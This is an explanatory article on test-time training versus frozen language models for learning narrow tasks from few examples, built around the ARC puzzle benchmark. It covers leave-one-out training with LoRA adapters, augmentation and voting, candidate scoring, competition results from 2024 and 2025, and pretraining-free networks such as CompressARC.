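# Test-time training versus frozen models for learning a narrow task

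## What test-time training is and what the dispute is about

Test-time training (TTT) means continuing to train a machine-learning model while it is in use. When a new task arrives, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers using data taken or built from that task, produces an answer, and usually discards the adjustment. Developers instead train most language models on a large, general body of text and leave their numbers fixed once they are in use, an arrangement that Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) call "train then deploy" in *Select-TTT*. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters when someone needs a model to do one narrow task and has only a handful of examples. The model could learn from those examples by changing its numbers, but a large general model might do as well or better with the examples simply included in its input.

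### How a model learns, and how it stops

A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights through many small gradient updates. The smallest possible case has a single weight w, and the model predicts y as w times x. Say w is 1 and the training example is x = 2, y = 6. The model predicts 2, which is 4 too low. A loss function turns that error into a quantity to make small; half the squared error is a common choice, and here it comes to 8. The gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes, which for this loss is (wx − y)x, or −8. An update moves the weight a short way against the slope:

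w_new = w − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, the weight goes from 1 to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88. Training a language model adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way. Its loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in the text.

Broad pretraining is a long series of updates to a model's weights, using a very large amount of general data, mostly internet text and code, before anyone has a particular task in mind. A frozen model has weights that do not change while it is in use, whatever its developers trained it on before.

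A frozen model can still pick up a task from examples. This is in-context learning: the user puts solved examples into the model's input, followed by a new case. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, write it as

ŷ_(k+1) ~ LM( · | x_1, y_1, …, x_k, y_k, x_(k+1) )

which says that the model LM draws its answer to the new input x_(k+1) given k earlier inputs and their correct outputs. The weights do not move. A reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of working before it answers, does not change this. The chain gives the model more text to condition on, and the weights are the same at the end as at the start.

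Ordinary fine-tuning does move the weights. Developers run further gradient updates on examples of a task before release, and the same modified model then serves everybody. TTT puts that step inside the act of answering. In the notation of Akyürek and colleagues, the process starts from weights θ_0, builds a temporary training set D for the test task d, and looks for

θ_d = argmin_θ Σ L(LM(d′; θ)), summed over the items d′ in D

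where L is the loss. In practice that means a small number of gradient steps from θ_0, with no attempt to reach the true minimum. The model answers with θ_d, and the next task begins again from θ_0. Often the steps touch only an adapter (the usual kind goes by the name LoRA), a small set of added weights that sits alongside the main ones. A model with a freshly trained adapter does not count as frozen, even though nearly all of its weights stayed where they were.

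Test-time training and in-context learning can be used together. Akyürek and colleagues keep the solved examples in the input and also train the model on them, so their experiments compare in-context learning alone with in-context learning plus a weight update.

The literature also uses a looser term, "test-time adaptation", which causes some confusion. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both gradient descent at test time and search, including the search a reasoning model performs in its chain of thought. The paper reports that all the top teams in a 2024 puzzle competition used test-time adaptation. This does not mean they all changed weights, since one of the top three entries was a brute-force search over programs.

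### Three separate choices

Comparing TTT with frozen models involves at least three separate choices, though arguments about TTT often treat "pretrained and frozen" and "trained at test time" as opposite ends of one scale. The first choice is what data the model saw beforehand: broad data, tasks of the same kind as the test tasks (in-domain training), both, or nothing. The second is whether its weights last change before use or during it. The third is what information about the task it receives, which could be a written instruction, some solved examples, or only the bare input. These choices can be combined fairly freely.

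| System | Training beforehand | Last change of weights | Information about the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chatbot with examples pasted into the prompt | Broad | Before use | Solved examples, usually an instruction |
| Fine-tuned invoice sorter | Broad, then in-domain | Before use | Bare input |
| Leading TTT entry in the 2024 ARC puzzle competition | Broad, then in-domain | During use | Solved examples |
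| Network started from random weights on one puzzle | None | During use | Solved examples |

*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) describes 2024 competition entries that trained on ARC puzzles before the contest and then trained again on the test puzzles during it, under a compute limit. The winning team, the ARChitects, started from a general model with 8 billion weights, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). The model's weights therefore changed in three stages: during its original training, before the contest, and during the contest. If such a system beats a frozen chatbot, we can't tell from the score alone whether the advantage came from what it trained on or from continuing to train during the test.

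TTT is useful mainly when something becomes known only at the moment of use, especially when that something is the task itself. A company that wants its invoices sorted into twelve categories, and has a few hundred sorted ones, knows the task months ahead. It can fine-tune a model, test it and freeze it, and further training on each new invoice would probably add cost with little benefit. In other cases, a developer may know the kind of task but not the particular one, and can then generate many similar tasks and train on those in advance. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the ARC competitions, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that dense enough training of this sort can reduce or remove the need for adaptation at test time.

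The invoice job is also a scoped task, meaning it has known inputs, a known output format and a definite test of correctness. "Make our billing fairer to customers" is ill-defined because nobody has fixed the goal, the limits or the test of success in advance. TTT needs data to train on, and solved examples of a scoped task are the most convenient kind.

### The ARC puzzles

Much of the argument runs through one family of scoped tasks, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC (now ARC-AGI), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). An ARC task consists of a few solved examples, or demonstration pairs, and one or more test inputs. Each pair shows an input grid and its correct output grid, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and an unstated rule links the two. There are 3.3 pairs per task on average. Here is an invented puzzle, much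 smaller than the real ones, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
     Pair 1              Pair 2              Pair 3           Test
  in      out         in      out         in      out         in
1 0 0    0 0 1      0 0 0    0 0 0      0 4 7    7 4 0      5 0 0
0 0 0    0 0 0      2 0 0    0 0 2      0 0 0    0 0 0      5 6 0
0 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 0    0 0 0      3 0 0    0 0 3      0 0 8
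```

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, so the correct test output has the rows 0 0 5, 0 6 5 and 8 0 0. On its own, pair 1 also fits a quarter turn clockwise, a slide of two cells to the right, and a rule that pushes every coloured cell against the right edge. Pair 2 rules out the quarter turn, and the top row of pair 3 rules out the slide and the push.

The solver gets two attempts at each test input, and the usual measure, pass@2, counts an output as solved if either attempt is exactly right. A grid with eight of its nine cells correct gets no credit. Random guessing has almost no chance of success, because even a 3 by 3 grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways, and a 30 by 30 grid in 10^900.

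The pairs also let a solver check its own work. If it writes its rule as a short program, it can run the program on the demonstration inputs and compare the results with the given outputs. A procedure that checks a proposed answer this way is called a verifier. A verifier can pass a wrong program. For example, if only pairs 1 and 2 are available, the push-to-the-wall program passes but then gets the test wrong. Rotating a whole task, or swapping two colours throughout, produces a task variant that still obeys one consistent rule. TTT systems for ARC multiply their training data with these variants and with leave-one-out tasks, which are practice tasks where the system must predict one pair's hidden output from the other pairs.

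Keeping some tasks secret protects the benchmark from memorisation. ARC-AGI-1, the original version, has 400 public training tasks, 400 harder public evaluation tasks, 100 semi-private tasks and 100 private ones. The organisers use the semi-private tasks to test commercial models that run on their owners' servers, which carries some risk of leakage. They never release the private tasks. Entrants in 2024 submitted code, which ran for up to twelve hours on a single graphics processor with no internet connection. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format, with 120 tasks in each of the two hidden sets. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the static grids with interactive games whose rules and aims the player has to discover.

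This arrangement makes it hard to compare TTT with frozen models. The largest frozen models run on their owners' servers, so they cannot enter the offline contest on the private set, where many of the best-known TTT scores were achieved. Chollet and colleagues estimated in the 2024 report that the leaderboard open to commercial models allowed about a thousand times as much compute as the offline competition. The task sets for ARC-AGI-1 also differ in difficulty, with the public evaluation tasks generally turning out easier than the private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers matched the sets on human accuracy to within one percentage point.

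Still, ARC comes closer than most benchmarks to isolating the question. Each task has its own rule, and the design assumes that neither the solver nor its developer has seen the task before. The puzzles require concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry, but no language or facts about the world, so a model trained on much of the internet should have little advantage, and for years it had none. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when prompted directly. The winner of the 2020 competition scored 20% on the private set with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Four years later the record was only 33%, although language models had grown more than ten-thousandfold. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. During the 2024 competition, a team called MindsAI raised the record to 55.5% with a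 system built around TTT. That jump is the main reason the debate settled on ARC. However, ARC suits TTT better than most ordinary jobs do, because few of them come with solved examples that can be rotated and recoloured and still be valid.

### Where the idea comes from

Training on the case at hand is older than deep learning. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces one of its earliest forms to *Local Learning Algorithms* (Bottou and Vapnik, 1992), whose procedure took each test input and trained on the stored examples nearest to it before making a prediction. Most methods fit a single global model to all the data, whereas the local models surveyed by Atkeson (1997) fit the data only in a region around the query. Léon Bottou's note on the research, *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, reports that the algorithm was quite slow but had an error rate of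 3.3% on a benchmark of scanned characters, better than any earlier system. Vladimir Vapnik's principle of transduction sums up the approach: "get the answer that you really need, but not a more general one". Language researchers later fine-tuned models on the text the models were processing and called it dynamic evaluation.

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a paper on image recognition, made "test-time training" a common name. It addressed the problem of classifying photographs unlike the training set, such as blurred or noisy ones, with no labels to learn from. The method turns the test photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle, which is known. Ten gradient steps on this task adjust the layers that the angle-predictor shares with the classifier. The classifier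 then gives its answer, and the standard version of the method discards the update. On CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected image test on which existing models make about twice their usual number of errors, the method cut the error rate slightly, from 16.7% to 15.9%, compared with a network that had learned both tasks in advance and then stayed fixed. The gains were larger on badly corrupted images, especially when the updates carried over from one image to the next.

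The same paper proves that, for smooth, convex losses, a small enough gradient step on the exercise lowers the loss on the real task whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction (their inner product is sufficiently positive). Deep networks do not meet the convexity condition, but across 75 test sets the measured agreement between the gradients correlated strongly with the improvement (0.93 for the standard version). The exercise therefore has to be relevant to the real task. On video frames of aeroplanes, the method gained nothing over the fixed network. Many of those frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and a plane in open sky looks plausible at any angle.

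Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman brought TTT to ARC in 2023. The training signal is much more direct in ARC, because the demonstration pairs include correct outputs for the same task the model has to solve.

### A different method with the same name

A separate line of research also uses the label TTT. It concerns layers with "fast weights", a small block of weights inside the network that changes as the network works through a long input. In the simplest version that Sun, Li and colleagues give, the rule after each token x_t is

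W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

where the loss ℓ measures how badly the layer reconstructs the token from a corrupted copy. This is the gradient update from the one-weight example, applied token by token. Its purpose is cheap memory. The attention mechanism in a standard language model looks back over every earlier token, so each new token costs more than the last, whereas a block of weights of fixed size costs the same however long the text grows. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model of 3 billion weights that gained from longer inputs in the same way as one with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, write the prompt into the fast weights of an existing model and restore the originals after each sample.

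Wu and colleagues tested one such compression method on questions about long chat histories and found that it raised accuracy only from 33.4% to 33.6%, because it stored irrelevant passages as strongly as the ones that held the answer. Akyürek and colleagues call the fast-weight usage related to theirs but distinct, which seems right. The mechanism overlaps, but the fast-weight papers study how to retain a long text efficiently, with attention as the rival method. Success at that is very weak evidence about whether a model can learn a new rule from three solved examples.

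### The three views

There are three main positions on how a model should learn a narrow task from few examples. The first is that the task's own examples can be enough, without broad pretraining. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network of only 76,000 weights that starts from random values, trains only on the puzzle it is solving, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. The second position is that developers should train a model broadly, usually add in-domain training, and let the weights change again for each new task, because a handful of examples can redirect knowledge a model already has but can hardly create it. The third is that developers should keep the weights frozen, give a large general model the examples in its input, and let it reason for as long as the problem needs, with a verifier to catch mistakes where one exists.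 The factual dispute between the first position and the other two is whether broad pretraining is necessary. The second and third differ on whether changing the weights achieves anything that putting the same examples in the input would not.

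## The case for pretraining a model and then training it on each task

Most people who think a pretrained model should train again on every new task came to that view by competing on ARC. They start from a 2024 report in which Chollet and colleagues argued that standard deep learning works by relating new situations to those met in training, so a frozen network that cannot adapt or recombine its knowledge during use will fail on a task whose rule is new to it. On this view, the new rule has to go into the weights, which can only happen once the task arrives.

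Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, reach the same conclusion. They argue that deep learning needs both the network and the optimiser, the procedure that applies the gradient updates, to produce useful abstractions. An ordinary deployment uses only the trained network, but Cole and Osman, who competed as MindsAI, also run the optimiser on each puzzle.

Cole and Osman illustrate why a model might need to update its weights with a puzzle whose answer is the colour of the line that crosses no other line. The first few pairs also fit "the thinnest line". A network that encodes the grids by line thickness may discard the information about crossings early on, and later processing can't recover it. The solver has to process the grids again with a different framing, and changing the weights is one way to do this. Cole and Osman also expect training to help with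 precision, since a model may find the right rule and still get a cell or two wrong, and ARC gives credit only if the whole grid is correct. If a model got each cell of a 10 by 10 grid right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole grid right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per cell, it would get the whole grid right 90% of the time. Some of the large gains from TTT on ARC could therefore come from more accurate execution of rules the model had already found.

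On the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the MindsAI model (a mid-sized LongT5, pretrained on text) scored 5% when it answered directly, 13% when it voted across rotated and flipped copies of the puzzle, and 39% when it first trained on the puzzle and then voted. Cole and Osman did not report a score for training without voting. They updated all the weights and used no adapter. They call long prior training on ARC-like puzzles indispensable. In their account, it teaches the model habits such as preferring simple rules and checking a guess against every pair, and without it, test-time training would go toward learning basic facts about the format.

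Supporters of TTT disagree about what the update does. Cole and Osman think it creates new abstractions. Chollet and colleagues describe it as a shallow recombination of the many specialised functions already in the weights, whereas program search combines a few general operations deeply. The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 competition, think that models often already have the necessary abilities and that the hard part is bringing them out reliably. Under all three accounts, TTT should help, but the implications for frozen models differ. If the ability is already present, a better prompt or a longer chain of reasoning might bring it out just as well.

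### How the training works

Akyürek and colleagues describe the best-documented version of the method in a paper first titled *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on puzzles similar to ARC's. Most of these puzzles came from RE-ARC, Michael Hodel's collection of programs that generate new pairs for each of the 400 public training tasks. They also had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write 6,426 new puzzle generators. To their surprise, models trained without the machine-written puzzles did better after TTT, so the final system left them out. Models fine-tuned on different data scored about the same before TTT but quite differently after it, so a developer can't choose the best starting model just by testing frozen ones.

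When a test puzzle arrives, a program builds a training set from its demonstration pairs. The small mirror puzzle from the previous section has three pairs, so it gives three leave-one-out tasks:

```
Practice task A:  show pairs 2 and 3, predict the output of pair 1
Practice task B:  show pairs 1 and 3, predict the output of pair 2
Practice task C:  show pairs 1 and 2, predict the output of pair 3
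```

Task C is the most informative, because pairs 1 and 2 do not rule out pushing every coloured cell to the right edge. For the top row of pair 3, the push rule gives 0 4 7 and the mirror rule gives 7 4 0, which is the true output. A model that leans towards the push rule therefore gets a high loss, and the gradient moves it towards the mirror rule.

The program then transforms each practice task, applying the same change to every grid in it. The changes include quarter and half turns, flips, enlargements, shifts and reflections attached to the side of the grid, with colours shuffled as well. If the original rule is y = f(x) and the transformation is t, the new task obeys the rule

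f′ = t ∘ f ∘ t⁻¹

which means undoing the transformation, applying the old rule and transforming again. For the mirror puzzle, a quarter turn produces a rule that mirrors from top to bottom. The variants therefore teach a family of related rules, and the model has to work out from the pairs on show which member of the family applies.

Three solved examples can produce 189 practice tasks. Any of the three pairs can be hidden, and each choice comes in its original order plus two reshuffles, which makes nine tasks. Akyürek and colleagues list 20 transformations, so each of the nine has 21 versions, including the untransformed one. These counts are illustrative, because the paper caps practice tasks at 250 per puzzle and gives no typical number. Some of the reshuffles also repeat an order, because only two pairs are shown.

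The model trains on this set through a LoRA adapter, a new one for each puzzle, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights, and an adapter of rank 128 adds only about 1 million beside it. Training minimises

L(θ) = Σ_d [ Σ_(n=2..K) ℓ(y_n | x_1, y_1, …, x_n; θ) + ℓ(y_test | x_1, y_1, …, x_K, y_K, x_test; θ) ]

where d runs over the practice tasks, K is the number of pairs on show in each, θ stands for the adapter's weights and ℓ is the usual language-model loss on the tokens of an output grid. In practice task C, K is 2. The model predicts the output of pair 2 after seeing pair 1, then predicts the hidden output of pair 3 after seeing both. The sum starts at n = 2 because nothing reveals the rule before the first output. The model passes over the set twice in batches of two, which for 189 practice tasks means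 about 190 updates.

### How the model answers

The trained model does not simply answer once. The program gives it the puzzle in several orientations (quarter turn, half turn and three kinds of flip, as well as the original), with the demonstration pairs in two different orders each time. For each transformation t, it reverses the change on the predicted grid:

y_t = t⁻¹( LM( t(puzzle) ) )

Six orientations and two orders give 12 predictions, which are all converted back to the original orientation. A first round of voting keeps up to three grids from each orientation. If an orientation produced fewer than three different grids, the program builds extra candidates from the most common rows or columns. A second round picks the two most frequent grids overall as the two permitted attempts, with ties going to the untransformed version.

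Each orientation on its own scored fairly poorly, and the diagonal flip scored worst. The two-stage vote scored higher than a single vote over all the predictions, and close to an imaginary judge who always picks the correct grid when it is among the candidates. Voting doesn't change the weights, so a frozen model could use it too.

### Results on ARC and what each part contributed

After TTT, the 8-billion-weight model solved 47.1% of all 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. When Akyürek and colleagues applied the same procedure to a neural model that another team had trained on a larger set of synthetic puzzles, the score rose to 53.0%. Adding that team's program-writing model raised the score to 61.9%, slightly above the average person's 60.2%.

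The paper is inconsistent about how much of the 47.1% came from TTT. Its results table lists the fine-tuned model at 18.3% without TTT, but its text gives 39.3%, which is the table's figure for the other team's neural model. The 39.3% may have been copied from the wrong row. However, the paper also reports that its 8-billion-weight model scored 36% before TTT on a smaller development set, which is hard to reconcile with 18.3% on the full one. TTT clearly improved the score, but the full-set results do not establish whether the gain was 8 points or 29.

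The claim that TTT raised accuracy up to sixfold comes from that development set of 80 public evaluation tasks, split evenly across four difficulty levels. The smallest model, with 1 billion weights, solved 5 tasks without TTT and 29 with it. Akyürek and colleagues used the same model to test the effect of changing one part of the training.

| Version of the method | Tasks solved out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
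| Full method | 29 |
| Lower-precision training to save memory | 26 |
| No loss on the outputs of the pairs on show | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all the test tasks | 22 |
| Practice tasks with no solved pairs in the input | 18 |
| No transformed variants | 13 |
| No TTT | 5 |

A difference of three tasks out of 80 is too small to mean much, especially since the paper reports no error bars and the transformations were chosen using the same 80 tasks. The larger drops are more informative. Without transformed variants, the method lost 16 of its 29 solved tasks, more than with any other change to the training. A job whose examples have no such variants would probably gain much less from the method.

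The model solved 11 fewer tasks when the solved pairs were removed from the input and it was trained to map an input grid directly to an output grid. The mirror puzzle suggests why. If a grid has one coloured cell in its top right corner, the original rule moves the cell to the top left, but the quarter-turned variant moves it to the bottom right. Without solved pairs in the input, the model can't tell which rule the practice task follows. The update works best when it trains the model to use the examples, so TTT looks more like an aid to in-context learning than a replacement for it.

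One adapter trained on all 80 puzzles together still solved 22 of them, so 17 of the 24 tasks gained from TTT did not require separate weights for each puzzle. This is some evidence against the idea that each new rule has to go into the weights, because most of the benefit might come from general practice at puzzles of this difficulty. But the shared adapter had also trained on every puzzle's own pairs, so it may have stored many rules at once.

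Model size mattered less after test-time training. Larger models did better before it, but the models with 1 and 3 billion weights scored the same afterward.

The public score also needs some discounting. On the 2024 leaderboard, the combined system scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, and the organisers treat a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting. The semi-private tasks may be harder, but Akyürek and colleagues themselves warn that the public puzzles could have been in the Llama models' pretraining data.

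### Results on language tasks

Akyürek and colleagues also tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language and reasoning tasks. For each task, they put ten solved examples in the model's input and compared its performance with and without training on those examples for about 40 gradient steps. The practice tasks used different orderings of the examples, since sentences can't be rotated. They averaged the results over five random choices of the ten examples.

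Test-time training beat in-context learning by at least five points on nine tasks and by two to five points on three more. On thirteen tasks, the two methods scored within two points of each other. Test-time training did worse on two tasks, by two to five points on questions about a small table of penguins and by at least five points on evaluating Boolean expressions such as "not (true and false)".

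Several of the tasks that gained depend on a convention that is easier to show with examples than to explain in instructions. One asks for the correct order of adjectives, another for the misspelling that makes a film or band name funny, and another for the more sarcastic of two sentences. Recommending films, naming shapes from drawing commands and closing brackets correctly also improved. Multistep arithmetic, sorting words and logical deduction barely changed, probably because a pretrained model has already learned the procedure and only has to carry it out, so ten more examples add little. The pattern is rough, because following a series of swaps between people is also a procedure, and TTT helped there, most of all with seven objects to track. Gains on twelve of the 27 tasks show that TTT can work without grids, but it doesn't help in general, even when a task has clear answers and solved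 examples.

### Writing a program or predicting the grid

The other team's models came from *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Induction here means finding a function that turns every demonstration input into its output, then applying it to the test input. Transduction means predicting the test output directly, as TTT systems for ARC usually do. Li and colleagues trained one copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama model for each approach, with up to 400,000 synthetic puzzles. The puzzles came from programs that people had written for 160 of ARC's training tasks, and from new programs that language models made by mixing and altering those.

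For induction, the model wrote up to 20,000 Python programs per puzzle, and a verifier kept those that reproduced every demonstration output. About 9% of the programs that passed this check still gave the wrong test output. Induction solved 38.0% of the public evaluation tasks, and transduction with TTT solved 43.0%. A combined system that used a program when one passed the check, and transduction's prediction otherwise, solved 56.75%.

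The combination helped because the two models solved different puzzles. In an earlier experiment that trained both on the same puzzles, one model usually failed the tasks that the other solved, and this held after retraining from different random starting points. Writing programs worked better for counting and for combining several operations, while direct prediction worked better for loosely defined visual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

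Li and colleagues also separated the effect of TTT from that of reranking, a way of choosing answers by how probable they remain when the puzzle is transformed. Their transduction model solved 29.1% of puzzles with neither, 35.3% with reranking alone, 39.3% with TTT alone and 43.0% with both. TTT added about 10 percentage points without reranking and 8 with it. This is the cleanest measurement of TTT among the ARC systems here, because the frozen model got the same in-domain training and the same method of choosing answers. The gain is far smaller than the sixfold improvement in the 1-billion-weight model.

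Another difference between the two TTT methods is that Li and colleagues pooled the test tasks for training, whereas Akyürek and colleagues gave each task its own adapter. Pooling takes less compute, but it requires many test tasks at once, so it suits a contest but not a user with a single problem. With separate adapters, more kinds of variants and a different voting method, Akyürek and colleagues raised the same neural model from 43.0% to 53.0%. The result does not show how much of the 10-point gain came from the separate adapters.

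The two groups disagree about whether TTT can replace program writing. Li and colleagues say it can't fully, because Akyürek and colleagues reached only 47.1% without borrowed models. Akyürek and colleagues reply that their version of TTT raised the share of program-solvable puzzles that Li's neural model could also solve from 42.2% to 73.5%. TTT therefore solved many of the puzzles that had previously needed programs, but adding programs still raised the overall score from 53.0% to 61.9%.

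Li's results also contradict a claim often used in favour of TTT. Chollet and colleagues wrote in the 2024 report that no frozen model predicting grids directly had scored above 11%. A cut-down version of Li's transduction model, with no TTT, scored 18% on the private set. One of Cole and Osman's larger models also scored 18% there with voting alone. Frozen models of that generation scored well below the best TTT systems, but the gap was smaller than the 11% figure implies.

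### Searching for candidates and scoring them

*Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes the ARChitects' system. The team fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on RE-ARC alone, because other synthetic puzzles might contain the ideas behind the evaluation tasks. They also cut the model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64 so that it could no longer merge neighbouring digits into one token. For each test puzzle, they ran 64 training steps on a smaller adapter, which took an average of 51 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

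Their main additions come after training. A language model writes a grid one token at a time, and the probability of the whole grid is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The ARChitects' program searches the possible grids depth first, extending one partial grid until it is complete or its running product falls below a threshold, usually 9%. The search runs over 16 transformed versions of the puzzle. At most 11 complete grids can pass the 9% threshold in each version, because the probabilities of different grids can't add up to more than 1. The search ended with an average of 9.3 candidates per puzzle, and the correct grid was among them for 76.0% of the public evaluation tasks.

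The same model then scores each candidate s by its probability under 16 transformations of the puzzle p, multiplied together:

score(s) = P(t_1(s) | t_1(p)) × … × P(t_16(s) | t_16(p))

Multiplying the probabilities penalizes a candidate that looks likely in some views but very unlikely in another. Suppose, with three views, that a wrong grid gets probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01, and the right one gets 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25. The wrong grid has the higher average, 0.37 against 0.28, but the right grid has the higher product, 0.0225 against 0.003. With the 9% threshold, choosing by the product solved 71.6% of the tasks, against 66.6% for the average and 63.5% for the single highest probability.

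Franzen and colleagues also prove a limited guarantee for this. Let P be the true distribution over answers, P_j the model's distribution in view j, and Q the normalised geometric mean of the m views. Then

KL(P‖Q) = (1/m) Σ_j KL(P‖P_j) + log Z

where KL measures how far a distribution lies from the true one, and Z is the total that the geometric mean must be divided by to make its probabilities sum to 1. Z is never more than 1, so log Z is zero or negative, and the combined distribution is at least as close to the truth as the views are on average. It gets closer the more the views disagree. The theorem does not promise to beat the best single view.

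The team measured the score on the public evaluation tasks as they added each part:

| Parts in use | 3-billion-weight model | 8-billion-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model, frozen | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| With TTT | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| With 16 transformed versions | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| With product scoring | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| With depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

For the larger model, TTT added 26 points and the later steps added 27. About half of the improvement over the frozen baseline therefore came from better ways of generating and choosing answers, which don't require training. The table doesn't include the frozen model with all the later steps, so it can't show how much TTT contributed to the finished system. Li's results suggest that the two kinds of improvement overlap.

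TTT is not useful for every task. Franzen and colleagues left it out for Sudoku because the rules never change, so they could teach them to the model before use and saw no reason to train on each puzzle. They fine-tuned their smaller model on 128,000 Sudoku puzzles, kept it frozen and used the same search and scoring. It solved 53% of 1,000 new puzzles.

### The 2024 and 2025 competitions

The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1 and took first prize in 2024. MindsAI scored higher, at 55.5%, but could not win because it did not publish its code. Cole and Osman give 58% as their best private score that year. The ARChitects and MindsAI were well ahead of the next entries, which scored 40%. Their lead is less impressive than it looks because the entries to the 2020 competition, taken together, had already solved 49% of the private tasks, nearly all by brute force. Many of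 the puzzles therefore did not require a system that learns.

ARC-AGI-2 was designed to be much less vulnerable to that kind of search. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* reports that the 2024 methods scored only in the low single digits when it appeared in 2025. The ARChitects replaced their model with one that fills in and revises a whole grid over many passes, and reached 16.53% on the new private set. MindsAI reached 12.64% with a more elaborate version of its earlier system. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won with 24.03% at about $0.20 per task.

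NVARC kept the ARChitects' general design and greatly enlarged the training data. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the team generated 266,000 puzzles by mixing concepts from existing ones and kept the 103,000 that passed its checks. Transformed copies brought the total to 3.26 million samples. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that the team trained a Qwen3 language model with at most 4 billion weights on these samples, then trained it again on each test puzzle through an adapter of rank 256. That is eight times the rank of the adapter the ARChitects had used at test time. The released model later scored 29.72% on hidden tasks.

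In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues credit TTT with the top scores in both years. This is fair in that both winners used TTT and the contest rules kept them from entering a giant commercial model. But NVARC's advance on the ARChitects' design came with millions of extra in-domain samples, so its score doesn't show that TTT itself had improved. Commercial models had passed NVARC's score on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025), and systems built on such models went further in 2026. According to ARC Prize, NVARC's entry was an ensemble that combined a pretrained language model with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of about 7 million weights that learns ARC without any broad pretraining.

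## The case for learning the task with no broad pretraining

TRM is one of several small networks that learned to solve ARC puzzles without training on internet text. Their makers see them as evidence that a narrow task needs only a small network and a small dataset. Mithil Vakde, who trained one of them for 67 cents, expects to beat every large language model soon.

ARC suits this claim because its puzzles require little of what a model learns from the internet. A small network also has less capacity to memorise a small dataset. A network that never trained on web text can't have learned the answers to the public puzzles from it. Language models may have, so Vakde disregards their scores on those puzzles. ARC Prize describes the approach as turning the network's weights into a program for the task, with the training that matters happening at test time.

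### CompressARC: one puzzle and no other data

CompressARC, the system Liao and Gu present in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), does all its training at test time. For each puzzle, it creates a new network of 76,000 random weights and trains it for 2,000 steps on that puzzle's demonstration pairs and test input. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. Liao and Gu consulted ARC's public training puzzles while designing the network, but the network never trains on them.

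The training follows the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) had already applied this principle to ARC, using simple hand-written models of coloured points and shapes.

The mirror puzzle from the first section shows why a short description might generalise. It has seven known grids of nine cells each, and storing each cell's colour, one of ten, takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A program that stored all seven grids would need about 209 bits for them, and it could fill in the missing output with anything. A program that stored only the four inputs, at about 120 bits, and applied a mirror rule to them would be shorter as long as the rule took fewer than 89 bits to write. It would also print the correct test output, because it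 applies the same rule to all four inputs.

There is a more general reason to trust the shorter program. Fewer than 2^(L+1) programs have a length of L bits or less, while D bits of data can take 2^D different values. If the data were random, the chance that any of those programs printed them would be less than

2^(L+1) / 2^D = 2^(L+1−D)

Fewer than one in 500 million random datasets can be produced by a program 30 bits shorter than the data, so a dataset with such a program almost certainly contains a real pattern. That pattern may not extend to the missing grid, however. Two rules of similar length may fit the pairs, as mirroring and pushing to the wall do when only the first two pairs are available. The lengths also depend on the programming language, since a mirror rule is short only if the language makes mirroring easy to express.

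Nobody can search through all the short programs, so Liao and Gu consider only programs that follow one template:

```
1. Draw a set of random numbers, z, using seed 1.
2. Run a network with weights θ on z to get a probability
   for every colour in every cell of every grid.
3. Draw the grids from those probabilities, using seed 2.
```

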